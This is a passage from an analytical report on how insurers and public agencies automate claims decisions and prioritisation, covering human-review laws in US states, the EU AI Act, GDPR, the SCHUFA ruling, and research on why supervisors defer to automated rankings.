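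AI Jim also makes the route decision for the claims it passes on. It chooses an expert by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule, and the claim is already on that person's list when they log in. Another program supplies instructions for the next steps and, where possible, determines whether the policy covers the loss. The expert may have full authority over the payment, but someone who wanted to question the route would first have to notice that software had chosen it.

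### Systems that can approve but not refuse

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer for injuries from accidents, introduced a favourable-only system in September 2018. The system makes an outcome decision: whether to accept an injury for cover. ACC (2018) explained the method in a technical summary. Before then, staff reviewed more than two million claims a year by hand. They accepted over 96% of these claims, and about 90% needed no further information.

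The software first estimates the probability of acceptance for each diagnosis on the claim form, using a statistical model that ACC built from 12 million past claims. It immediately accepts claims that score above a threshold. For claims just below the threshold, a second model estimates complexity, and the software accepts the simple ones because they cost little and would not benefit from a closer look. Claims well below the threshold go to staff.

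Fixed rules can overrule the models, but only to send a claim to human review. If a form lists an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning, the model would probably recommend accepting the sprain, but the low score for the poisoning sends the whole claim to a person. Claims with very rare diagnoses and claims that arrive a year or more after the accident go to staff automatically.

According to a privacy assessment by ACC, only staff can decline a claim, and every claim that the system holds back goes to a suitable person or team. Staff can also correct the system's approvals. Under an internal ACC procedure, an administrator checks whether the software decided correctly on the data entered at registration, and ACC can revisit cover later if new information arrives.

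ACC's *How we assess claims*, last updated in August 2020, describes the score as the probability that a person would accept the claim. The system therefore reproduces the past practice of ACC's staff, including any mistakes they made consistently.

It also affects who waits. eHealthNews.nz reported that accepted patients, who once waited weeks for a letter, could get a text message within seconds, but patients whose claims are held don't get an instant answer. Age influences the score less than any other factor, but the estimated probability of acceptance is highest for children under 10 and lowest at age 20. Near the threshold, that small difference could send a 20-year-old's claim to the manual queue when a child's claim for the same injury would be accepted automatically.

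The US Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* programme speeds up some applications for disability benefits, a form of public insurance. It uses a predictive model to find applications that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. The programme has operated nationally since February 2008. The agency's research note *Quick Disability Determination Cases* traces it to preparations for an expected rise in applications.

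By default, the model's flag takes effect. According to the Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the software scores an application when a field office transfers the electronic file to the state agency that will decide it. The claims representative then sees an alert, and an experienced examiner handles the flagged case as a priority and makes the decision. Under the federal regulation reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Quick disability determination process*, an examiner who can't decide fully in the claimant's favour must return the case to the ordinary procedure.

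Staff have more power to slow a case down than to speed it up. Under the Social Security Administration's *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes* (2023), designated employees can remove a QDD flag and later reinstate it, but nobody can add one by hand. If the model misses a suitable application, staff must prioritise it another way. State staff can add a CAL flag for certain severe conditions, and field offices can mark terminal illnesses.

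Data entry can therefore matter a great deal. The 2024 instructions warn staff to be careful with abbreviations because the model needs complete information. If staff enter an obscure abbreviation for an illness, the claimant could miss out on a flag that no employee has the power to add.

QDD's criteria favour applications that are likely to succeed and quick to decide, which may not come from the people in greatest need. People with complicated illnesses wait behind simpler cases.

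Allowing software to make only favourable decisions has a weakness when the software orders claims. Moving one claim up pushes others back, so software that may only speed claims up still makes adverse decisions about the claims it leaves alone. Automatic payments don't have this side effect, because paying one household doesn't delay the next.

### Which claims need a person?

Reviewing every decision would take up much of the time that automation saves. A simple rule tells an insurer when a review is worth its cost:

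(system error rate − error rate after review) × loss per error > cost of review

Suppose the system is wrong on 4% of claims, a review brings that down to 1%, and each review costs £25. Reviewing 100 claims then costs £2,500 and prevents three errors, or about £833 per error prevented. The insurer should review claims where an average error would do more than £833 of harm.

The harm from a wrong decision can differ from the size of the claim. If the system wrongly pays £250 for spoiled food, the insurer loses £250, but wrongly refusing £250 to a family with no savings may harm them much more.

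For an order decision, the loss is the delay cost per day multiplied by the days lost. In the queue with 9 claims a week, a missed urgent claim waits 7.4 days instead of 0.7. With the same error rates and £25, reviewing a claim's rank pays if each of the 6.7 extra days costs more than about £124. At 9.8 claims a week, the model's mistake adds about 40 days to the wait, so review pays above about £21 a day, although the review also costs more when the queue is crowded.

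An insurer that relies on average error rates can also assign reviewers to the wrong claims. Suppose the system is wrong on 31% of one tenth of its claims and on 1% of the rest, for an average of 4%. If reviewers are wrong on 1% of both groups, review is worthwhile in the first group when an error would cost more than about £83. In the second group, review does not lower the error rate, so it is never worth its £25 cost.

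Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved a general version of this result. They use "triage" to mean deciding whether a model or a person handles each case. For any given model, they showed that the best policy sends a case to a person when

expected loss if the model decides − expected loss if the person decides > t

If every error costs the same amount, the left side becomes the difference in error rates for that case multiplied by the loss per error. The threshold t then takes the place of the £25. Okati and colleagues limit the share of cases that people can take instead of pricing each review, and t follows from that limit. If staff have time for every case on which they would do better than the model, t is zero. If they can take only 10 cases in 100, t rises until only the 10 that would benefit most from human review remain. A claim that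 would go to a person in a quiet week could therefore stay with the software after a storm.

They also found that a model trained to work alone is generally not the best one to use alongside people, because some of its training goes into cases that people will handle anyway. Their experiments used data from content moderation and scientific discovery, so the theorem is more likely to apply to insurance than any improvement they measured.

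Both rules require the reviewer's error rate, which an insurer can learn only by having someone else judge a sample of reviewed claims. The theorem requires it for each case, but nobody knows in advance whether a person will judge a new claim correctly. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict which cases should go to people, though that model can also be wrong.

Their most important assumption is that a person's errors don't depend on the system's advice. In their model the person decides alone, whereas a claims reviewer usually sees the system's recommendation first. If seeing it makes reviewers miss most of the system's mistakes, and the error rate after review is 3%, the threshold rises from £833 to £2,500. If reviewers accept every recommendation, the error rate stays at 4% and no review is worth paying for.

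The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. An insurer that counts only its own losses may treat a wrongful refusal as a saving unless the customer complains. If it also counts the household's loss, refusals will often pass the threshold while small payments don't. This is an economic argument for the favourable-only arrangement. Legal limits on automated refusals can require a person whatever the sum at stake.

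### How many insurers use AI in claims

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency that coordinates insurance supervision, surveyed 209 insurers in June 2023. Its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) found that 78 of them (37%) used AI in claims management, although some may have counted planned uses. In most areas of insurance, the AI suggested an answer and a person made the final decision, but approving and denying claims was an exception, with relatively high automation. One insurer reported using AI to assign tasks to employees, which in a claims team would be a route decision.

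EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) also described human oversight as the usual practice. It reported adoption rates of 50% in non-life insurance, which includes home and car cover, and 24% in life insurance. Those figures come from the 2023 survey, so they are more than three years old.

EIOPA's more recent *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) drew on 347 insurers in 25 countries but covered only AI that produces text, images or other content. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), reports that 65% of the insurers already used generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Only 84 of the 957 uses they reported involved agents, mostly at an early stage. EIOPA (2026) found that 64% of uses were aimed at internal work, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports.

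The lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, concluded that insurers treat a human in the loop as a core principle and are reluctant to let AI agents act unsupervised. But the insurers were describing their own practice, and a person can "make the final decision" either by studying the claim or by leaving the system's recommendation unchanged.

### The case for wider automation

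Speed is the most obvious argument for letting software act alone. ACC patients can learn that they have cover before they leave the doctor's surgery, and Allianz can pay simple claims from pet owners in Germany within hours.

Unlike ranking, automation removes work from the queue. In the worked example, when a team receives 9.8 claims a week and handles them in order of arrival, the average wait is 34.3 days. If software settled one claim in twelve, the team would receive about 9 a week, and the average wait would fall to 6.3 days. Small claims take less time than average to handle, so a real insurer would have to automate more of them to get the same benefit. Customers whose claims still need a person would also wait less.

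The gain is greatest after a disaster. Allianz built Nemo because spoiled-food claims were waiting after storms while its teams concentrated on more complex ones. ACC made a similar case for its own system, citing the volume of claims after the Christchurch earthquake.

ACC also expects more consistent decisions, so that two people with the same injury and the same answers on the form get the same result, whoever would have handled the file. But a system repeats its mistakes just as consistently. A badly chosen weight affects every similar claim until somebody changes it, whereas a tired handler may misjudge a few claims in an afternoon.

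Many in the industry still insist that a claims professional must decide. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said of Nemo, "By design, payout decisions are never automated", and presented this as a way to protect fairness, empathy and human judgement. Customers may also prefer a human decision. In a survey covered in Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers*, only about a third of respondents trusted AI-driven insurance decisions.

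There is also a practical reason to keep people involved in harder claims. The language models in InsClaimBench got at least a fifth of payment decisions wrong, compared with about 3% for claims experts. If a £25 expert review closed that gap, it would be worthwhile on claims where an error would cost more than about £150. Many spoiled-food claims would be near or below that threshold if the models did equally badly on them, but software is likely to do better on simple claims, which would raise the threshold.

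Janssen's assurance covers the decision to pay, but after a storm that produces thousands of small claims, a person or a system must also decide which of Nemo's summaries the claims professional opens first.

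## What do law and regulators require of the human decision-maker?

An insurer in California or England can let software decide which storm-damaged home a handler deals with first, and neither place has a rule specifically requiring a supervisor to approve the order of claims. Laws that require a human decision usually concern refusals, mostly in health insurance. Some rules on delay, deadlines and automated decisions also affect the order of claims, though few of their drafters seem to have considered prioritisation.

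### American health insurance laws

American states regulate most insurance, and their laws on AI in claims deal mainly with prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the patient's insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. These requests come before any claim for payment but, like claims, they wait in a queue until the insurer approves or refuses them.

California's law is among the strictest. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies to software that uses fixed rules as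 well as to trained models.

Other states have mostly chosen a weaker test, under which AI may contribute to an adverse decision but may not be the only basis for it. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), AI may not be "the sole means used to deny, delay, or modify" care. Nebraska's LB 77 of 2025 has a similar rule, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). That report describes California's law in the same terms, but the California ban doesn't contain the word "sole".

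That word matters in practice because a doctor who glances at a recommendation and signs it has arguably added a second basis for the decision. Washington guards against this by also requiring a licensed professional to evaluate the clinical issues before refusing care. Utah will go further from January 2027, when reviewers must use independent medical judgement that the AI's recommendation does not dictate, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

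Indiana's HB 1271 applies to claims for payment as well as prior authorization. Silverboard and colleagues explain that an insurer may not rely on AI alone to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one billed) unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record.

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) comes closest to regulating the order in which insurers handle claims. It bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis to "deny, delay, or downgrade" a request, and it defines a downgrade to include moving an urgent request into the standard group.

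| Law | Adverse steps it covers | Limit on software | Does it reach order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Deny, delay, modify | May not take the step | Perhaps, through "delay" |
| Washington SB 5395 | Deny, delay, modify | May not be the sole means | Perhaps, through "delay" |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Deny, delay, modify | May not be the sole basis | Perhaps, through "delay" |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Downcode a claim | May not be the sole basis | No |
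| Iowa HF 2635 | Deny, delay, downgrade | May not be the sole basis | Yes, when an urgent request becomes a standard one |

These laws cover health insurance, so none of them would help the owner of a flooded house. A law can also be strict about refusals without regulating the order in which claims are handled. Texas's SB 815 of 2025 bans AI from making adverse decisions on medical necessity, but the Kansas researchers report that it allows AI for administrative support. An insurer could plausibly describe prioritising claims as administrative support.

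### Is a low place in the queue a "delay"?

In California's text, "delay" seems to mean a deliberate decision to postpone care, although the word could cover every ranking by software, since a request ranked below another waits longer. When a health plan tells a doctor about a denial, delay or modification, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That requirement fits a deliberate decision better than it fits a request's low place in a list. But the wording could still cover software that leaves a request at the back of the list until the date for the operation has passed.

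Under the law, only a licensed professional may "deny or modify" a request for medical reasons, but that rule doesn't mention delay. The law may therefore allow an office clerk, but not a program, to set a request aside for a day or two.

Deadlines give patients firmer protection. California gives plans five business days for an ordinary decision once they have the information they need, and 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. Washington allows three calendar days, excluding holidays, for an ordinary electronic request and one day for an urgent one. Within those limits, the insurer can handle requests in any order.

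The rules that set deadlines also define part of what counts as urgent, so the insurer does not decide this alone. In Washington, a request is urgent if waiting could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or ability to recover, or if a doctor who knows the case believes that the patient would suffer severe pain that nothing else can adequately control. By contrast, a home insurer's software supplier can define urgency as the share of a building's value that a flood destroyed.

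Under Iowa's rule, software may be the first to read a request that a doctor has marked urgent, but it can't be the only basis for moving the request to the standard group. For requests made from January 2027, a physician in the same or a similar specialty must make that decision and sign a written statement of the reasons. If the doctor appeals, a different reviewer must hear the case. A request from a health professional who isn't a physician goes to a reviewer from that person's own field.

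This protects only requests that somebody has marked as urgent. If the doctor forgets to mark a request, the software can leave it among the routine ones without downgrading anything. The software can also move other urgent requests ahead of one that is marked urgent, which then waits longer but keeps its label.

### Florida's attempt to cover other insurance

Florida came close to extending mandatory human review to most kinds of insurance. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have covered home insurance, workers' compensation and health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a prepaid fee. It would have let AI recommend denying a claim, but a person with legal authority to deny that claim would have had to make the decision.

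Before refusing a claim or reducing a payment, the human decision-maker would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI, check the accuracy of its output, and conclude that the policy did not cover the claim or that the payment should be lower. The insurer would have had to record who made the decision, the date and time, and the basis for it, including anything the AI supplied. The letter to the customer would have had to include contact details, an identifier for the decision-maker, and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the refusal.

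These duties are much more specific than a requirement to keep a human in the loop. Okati and colleagues assumed that a reviewer's errors don't depend on the system's advice. The bill's duty of independent analysis was aimed at making that assumption true, but the bill didn't require reviewers to reach their own view before seeing the recommendation. The time stamps might have shown an examiner that one employee refused 80 claims in an hour, but the bill didn't require a record of how long each review took.

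Under the bill, an insurer could still have let software decide which claims to handle first. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis, notes that a committee had confirmed that only denials, partial denials and reductions needed human review.

The Florida House passed the bill 108–0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). The staff analysis noted that Florida's insurance code did not regulate insurers' use of AI, though the general rules on claims handling still applied.

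### What state regulators ask insurers to show

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model texts that each state can adopt. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, and expects them to keep a written programme for managing AI. Fred Karlinsky, an insurance lawyer, told regulators in June 2026 that 25 states had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC minutes.

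The bulletin covers claims handling broadly enough to include the order in which claims are handled, but it doesn't require a person to review any particular decision. Insurers should match their controls to the risk, based on the possible harm to consumers and how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer that lets a ranking take effect without a person checking it should therefore have stronger controls elsewhere, such as testing.

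Twelve states began piloting a set of questionnaires in March 2026 to find out what insurers do in practice. The draft released at the end of August, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, includes a row for "Catastrophe Triage" and lists adjuster assignments under claims. It therefore covers decisions about how claims are routed, and apparently the order in which they are handled after a disaster. Under the NAIC draft, a model has direct consumer impact if it augments or automates decisions related to consumers. Software that only advises a supervisor on the queue would probably meet that definition.

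For systems with such an impact, regulators can ask whether there is a human in the loop, whether the volume of transactions is high, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Together, the answers could show whether one supervisor is nominally overseeing thousands of claims. But regulators don't have to use the questionnaires, and the draft states that its questions about an insurer's AI programme don't create new requirements.

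In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope had widened. The change matters for prioritisation because many scoring models are fairly simple. A staff summary, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, describes new guidance on machine learning that uses generalised linear models as its example. These are standard statistical formulas that can estimate, for instance, how a claim's cost varies with the age of the house. The working group's timetable allowed for two more drafts and a vote on adoption at NAIC's autumn meeting.

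Edin Imsirovic of AM Best suggested a more demanding test in August. He told the regulators that an insurer should be able to show an example in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. He also asked whether reviewers have the information, time and authority to question a result. He said that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, but that most of this comes up in conversation and he has seen little documentation.

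Colorado may require the human decision-maker to have something closer to real authority. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, another lawyer on the June panel, said that the state's SB 26-189 makes companies designate a trained person who can override consequential automated decisions. The law would apply to the order in which claims are handled only if a claim's place in the queue counts as consequential.

California is still deciding whether it needs more rules. Its insurance department has asked insurers to explain by 30 December 2026 how they use and oversee AI, and has scheduled a public workshop for 15 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) lists human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology among the topics.

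### Why the EU AI Act leaves claims queues out

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Insurers use these to decide whether to cover someone and what to charge, whereas they prioritise claims after a customer has bought a policy and suffered a loss. The entry doesn't include home or car insurance.

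The same part of the EU AI Act's high-risk list covers some systems that rank cases, including those that prioritise the dispatch of police, firefighters and ambulances, and those that triage emergency patients. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong), and override or stop them. An insurer ranking flooded homes has no such duties under the Act, even though the ranking may affect someone who depends on powered medical equipment.

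The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not add claims handling to the list.

For uses outside the list, European regulators rely on existing insurance law. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains how national supervisors should apply that law to AI, including in claims management. It creates no new requirements, but insurers can use it to see what supervisors are likely to look for.

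An insurer should begin by assessing each system's possible impact. The criteria include how many customers it affects, whether any are vulnerable, how far it acts autonomously, and whether it serves "purely internal purposes" without decisions that directly affect customers. A claims queue doesn't seem purely internal in this sense, so it probably needs a fuller assessment. Customers never see the queue, but a ranking that adds weeks to a family's wait for a surveyor directly affects that family.

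The controls should then match the risk. EIOPA expects insurers to write down who is responsible for what and how staff should escalate problems, and to train staff for their roles. Human oversight should help find and reduce bias. When a system is too complex to explain fully and no suitable alternative exists, the insurer should add protections where necessary, such as more human oversight.

The insurer remains responsible for the system, even if it bought the software or outsourced some of the oversight. Its board is responsible for the overall use of AI and must have adequate knowledge of the risks. A board would struggle to defend not knowing that a vendor's default threshold determined which claims counted as "urgent".

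Under the Opinion, an insurer should also explain, when a customer asks, how AI influenced a decision that materially affected them. The Opinion doesn't require a person to approve each ranking or refusal. An insurer could use any of the five arrangements described earlier if its controls were strong enough for the risk, though having a supervisor who never looks at the queue would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

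### Can a score be a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. This right applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

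In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

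The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the referring court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

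A claims ranking could meet the first two conditions. Suppose a vendor's model places a house 280th in a queue of 300, handlers follow that order, and the supervisor has time to examine only 30 claims. The ranking then effectively determines when work on the house begins. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A supervisor who accepts the whole list with one click probably isn't meaningfully involved in the decision on claim 280.

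A significant effect is harder to establish. The applicant in the SCHUFA case was refused the loan, while a claimant with a low rank may still receive every pound owed. Ranks also change from hour to hour, and a two-day wait for money to replace spoiled food would rarely be significant enough. But under the guidance, how long an effect lasts and how much it changes a person's circumstances both matter. In the worked example where the queue receives 9.8 claims a week, an urgent claim that the model misses waits about 41 days. A family that can't live in its home during that time could plausibly argue that the rank affected it significantly.

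The SCHUFA ruling was about credit, and another court might not apply it to a claims queue. The ruling is more likely to cover a fraud score, because the score can take a claim out of the ordinary queue and expose the customer to an investigation. If the ruling did cover a claim's rank in the queue, the insurer would have to tell customers that it makes automated decisions of this kind and give them meaningful information about the logic. A claimant could then ask a person to reconsider the rank, which few can do today because they don't know the rank exists.

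Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A company can now generally make significant automated decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the focus is on what the supervisor did.

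Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information, which gives the insurer an incentive to leave such data out. To move up the claim from house C, the system needs to know that the man there is on home oxygen, but using that fact in a significant automated decision would trigger the stricter limits. A system that ignored his health would avoid those limits but rank him last. The insurer could instead have a person review every claim with a medical flag.

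### Older duties to handle claims promptly

Rules written long before insurers used AI restrict waiting times more directly. In Britain, rule 8.1.1R of the Financial Conduct Authority's insurance conduct rules, known as ICOBS, requires an insurer to "handle claims promptly and fairly". The insurer must also give the policyholder appropriate information on progress, not reject a claim unreasonably, and pay promptly once terms are agreed. These duties apply whether a supervisor or software such as a language model decides the order in which claims are handled.

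The rule sets no fixed number of days for "promptly", so insurers can treat urgent claims first. A ranking could still breach the rule by leaving some claims too long or by treating comparable customers unfairly. The regulator's Consumer Duty, which came into force for most products in July 2023, also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the regulator expects firms to consider vulnerable customers. If an insurer asks about medical equipment in the first phone call but ignores the answer when it ranks claims, it would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

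The Insurance Act 2015 also makes it a term of every insurance contract that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time. A reasonable time includes time to investigate and depends on factors such as the size and complexity of the claim. If the insurer breaches this term, the policyholder may be able to claim compensation for late payment.

Most American states have an unfair claims practices act, often based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). These acts typically require insurers to adopt reasonable standards for prompt investigation and to attempt prompt and fair settlement once liability is reasonably clear. Many apply only when the failure is deliberate, or frequent enough to be a general business practice. A faulty ranking system could meet the frequency test more easily than a careless handler, because it repeats the same error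 on every similar claim.

California's regulations add deadlines for most kinds of insurance. An insurer must acknowledge a claim and begin any necessary investigation within 15 calendar days of hearing about it. The insurer has 40 days after receiving proof of the claim to accept or deny it, or longer if it explains in writing why it needs more time. It must normally pay any undisputed amount within 30 days of accepting the claim.

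In the worked queue, these limits would become harder to meet as the team got busier. At 9.5 claims a week, an unflagged claim waits 15.9 days on average. If no one starts on a claim until its turn comes, the average unflagged claim would miss the 15-day limit. The insurer would have to add staff, start investigations earlier, or move old claims forward before the deadline.

Deadlines leave insurers a lot of freedom over which claims to handle first. A system could start work on an empty second home on day 1 and on house C on day 14 without missing the 15-day limit. If managers reward teams for avoiding missed deadlines, staff may even put an almost-late routine claim ahead of a new urgent one. A general duty of fairness could cover that choice, but fairness is much harder for an examiner to check than a date.

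### What AI developers require

Insurers that build claims tools on another company's language model must also follow that company's terms. The terms of three large developers mention insurance, but none specifically mentions the order in which claims are handled.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats claims processing and coverage decisions as high-risk uses, for which a qualified professional "must review the content or decision prior to dissemination or finalization". The company has clarified that these requirements apply to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A coverage letter drafted for a customer would fall under the rule more clearly than a ranking that only claims staff see.

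OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and list insurance among those areas. Refusing to rebuild a home is a high-stakes decision. Ranking a claim probably isn't if the claim is for spoiled food, but it could be if the claimant's house is uninhabitable. Google's policy on prohibited uses, dated December 2024, covers automated decisions in areas including insurance that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and lack human supervision. That wording fits refusing a claim better than making a claimant wait.

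These terms are contractual, so a developer can suspend an insurer's access for breaking them, but a policyholder generally can't enforce them. They also don't apply to the predictive models that many insurers build themselves, which do much of the ranking. An insurer could meet its language-model supplier's terms by having people review every letter and still let an in-house score determine the order of claims.

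### The argument over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review argue that only a person who can be held accountable should refuse someone care or money. According to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Tina Orwall, the senator who sponsored the bill, argued that "only physicians should have the power to make these determinations" because they have sworn to do no harm. Claims handlers take no such oath, but insurers can discipline them and regulators can question them.

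Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative at NAIC, described a "nobody home" problem at the June meeting, in which responsibility is spread across departments and vendors and the customer can't find anyone who understands the system well enough to fix a mistake. California's requirement to give the responsible professional's telephone number is a practical answer for customers who have received an adverse decision, but those still waiting for a decision don't get the letter with that number.

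Insurers' published objections have mostly been to the regulators' questionnaires. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism from trade groups. In comments published by NAIC, the life insurers' trade body ACLI asked for less complexity, protection for confidential information and more development before the pilot. Lindsey Stephani, speaking for mutual insurers in June, asked regulators to narrow the scope and consider whether simple predictive or rules-based models belonged in it. Review laws raise the same problem of scope. California's broad wording covers a one-line rule as well as a language model, while the last version of Florida's bill dropped an earlier reference to algorithms.

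A more basic objection is that existing law already holds the insurer responsible for a wrong refusal, whichever tool it used. The NAIC bulletin and EIOPA's Opinion largely take this approach. It works well when a customer notices the mistake and complains, but many people will not challenge a refusal that looks official. A review before the refusal can also protect people who would never complain, if the reviewer does more than accept the AI's recommendation.

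Review also takes staff time. The Florida analysts could not put a figure on insurers' costs, but the worked queue shows how a little extra work can lengthen waits. If the team refuses one claim in ten, and an independent analysis of each refusal takes half as long as handling an average claim, total work rises by 5%. With 9 claims arriving a week, the team's load rises from 0.9 to 0.945, and the average wait when claims are handled in order of arrival doubles from 6.3 days to 12.6. Hiring enough staff to do the extra work would bring the wait back to 6.3 days, so the objection to review is strongest just after a disaster, when an insurer can't hire quickly.

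Requiring a person to decide refusals is probably an acceptable burden in ordinary times. In an NAIC survey of 93 health insurers reported by the Kansas Legislative Research Department, 68% of those selling individual major medical cover used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and only 12% to deny them. A rule that lets software approve requests but requires a person to make any refusal would not affect most of those uses. Karlinsky told regulators that models should eventually perform well enough not to need continuous human intervention, but cautioned that it was too early to assume they already do.

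Applying the same rule to the order in which claims are handled could do harm, because urgent claims would wait longer whenever the supervisor had no time to approve the ranking. Iowa's rule avoids much of this delay because a person has to act only when the insurer wants to remove a request's urgent status. A home insurer could voluntarily adopt the same safeguard, letting software mark a flooded house as urgent at once but allowing only a supervisor to remove the mark.

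## What happens when supervisors defer to the system?

A rule that only a supervisor may remove an urgent mark protects a flooded household if the supervisor reads the file first. If the software proposes removing 40 marks and the supervisor approves every removal with one click, the software has in effect made the decision.

Supervisors defer when they accept the system's recommendation, whether or not anyone has checked it. This is often reasonable, because the recommendation is usually right, but it can also be automation bias. The insurer may be unable to distinguish the two from its records, since both appear as an accepted recommendation.

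### Why supervisors accept the ranking

The simplest cause of deference is lack of time. A supervisor who spent four minutes on each of 300 claims would need 20 hours, and the software might re-sort the list within hours. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of research, much of it on pilots and process operators, and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

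A long run of correct recommendations has a similar effect. In the worked example, the software leaves 83 of every 100 claims unflagged, and 81 of those are routine. A supervisor who opened unflagged files at random would read about 40 correctly ranked files for each urgent claim the software had missed. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If the same tendency applies to claim files, supervisors will miss a larger share of the errors as the software improves.

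Disagreeing with the system can also take more work than agreeing. Many systems let a user accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason for changing it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar burden in an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to correct each error they reported, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. The burden might matter less in an insurer's office, because a claims supervisor is accountable for the queue, while participants had little at stake beyond their pay. But a supervisor with 300 claims waiting also has less time for the extra work.

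Supervisors may also defer because they fear being blamed for overruling the system. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI tool had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient. When the tool had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. The experiment measured legal liability, not how managers treat staff, but a supervisor could reasonably expect a similar reaction after overruling software that turned out to be right.

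Suppose a supervisor thinks a ranking is wrong with probability p. Overriding it lowers the supervisor's expected blame only when:

p × blame for accepting a wrong ranking > (1 − p) × blame for a mistaken override

If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as a mistaken deferral, a supervisor who wants to minimise blame should override the system only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong. A supervisor who is 60% sure that a family needs help today would therefore leave the claim where it is. The threshold that would serve the family best is much lower, because a missed urgent claim usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

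Performance targets can add to this pressure. If an insurer counts overrides as errors, or measures how closely staff follow the software, staff have a reason to agree with it even when they have time to check its output. The best-known example is from the court case against UnitedHealth, discussed below.

### The missed claims at the back of the list

If the system ranks an urgent claim near the bottom of the list, the claim looks like any other there, and nothing prompts the supervisor to open it. A proposed refusal, by contrast, goes to a reviewer, who may examine it badly but knows that it exists.

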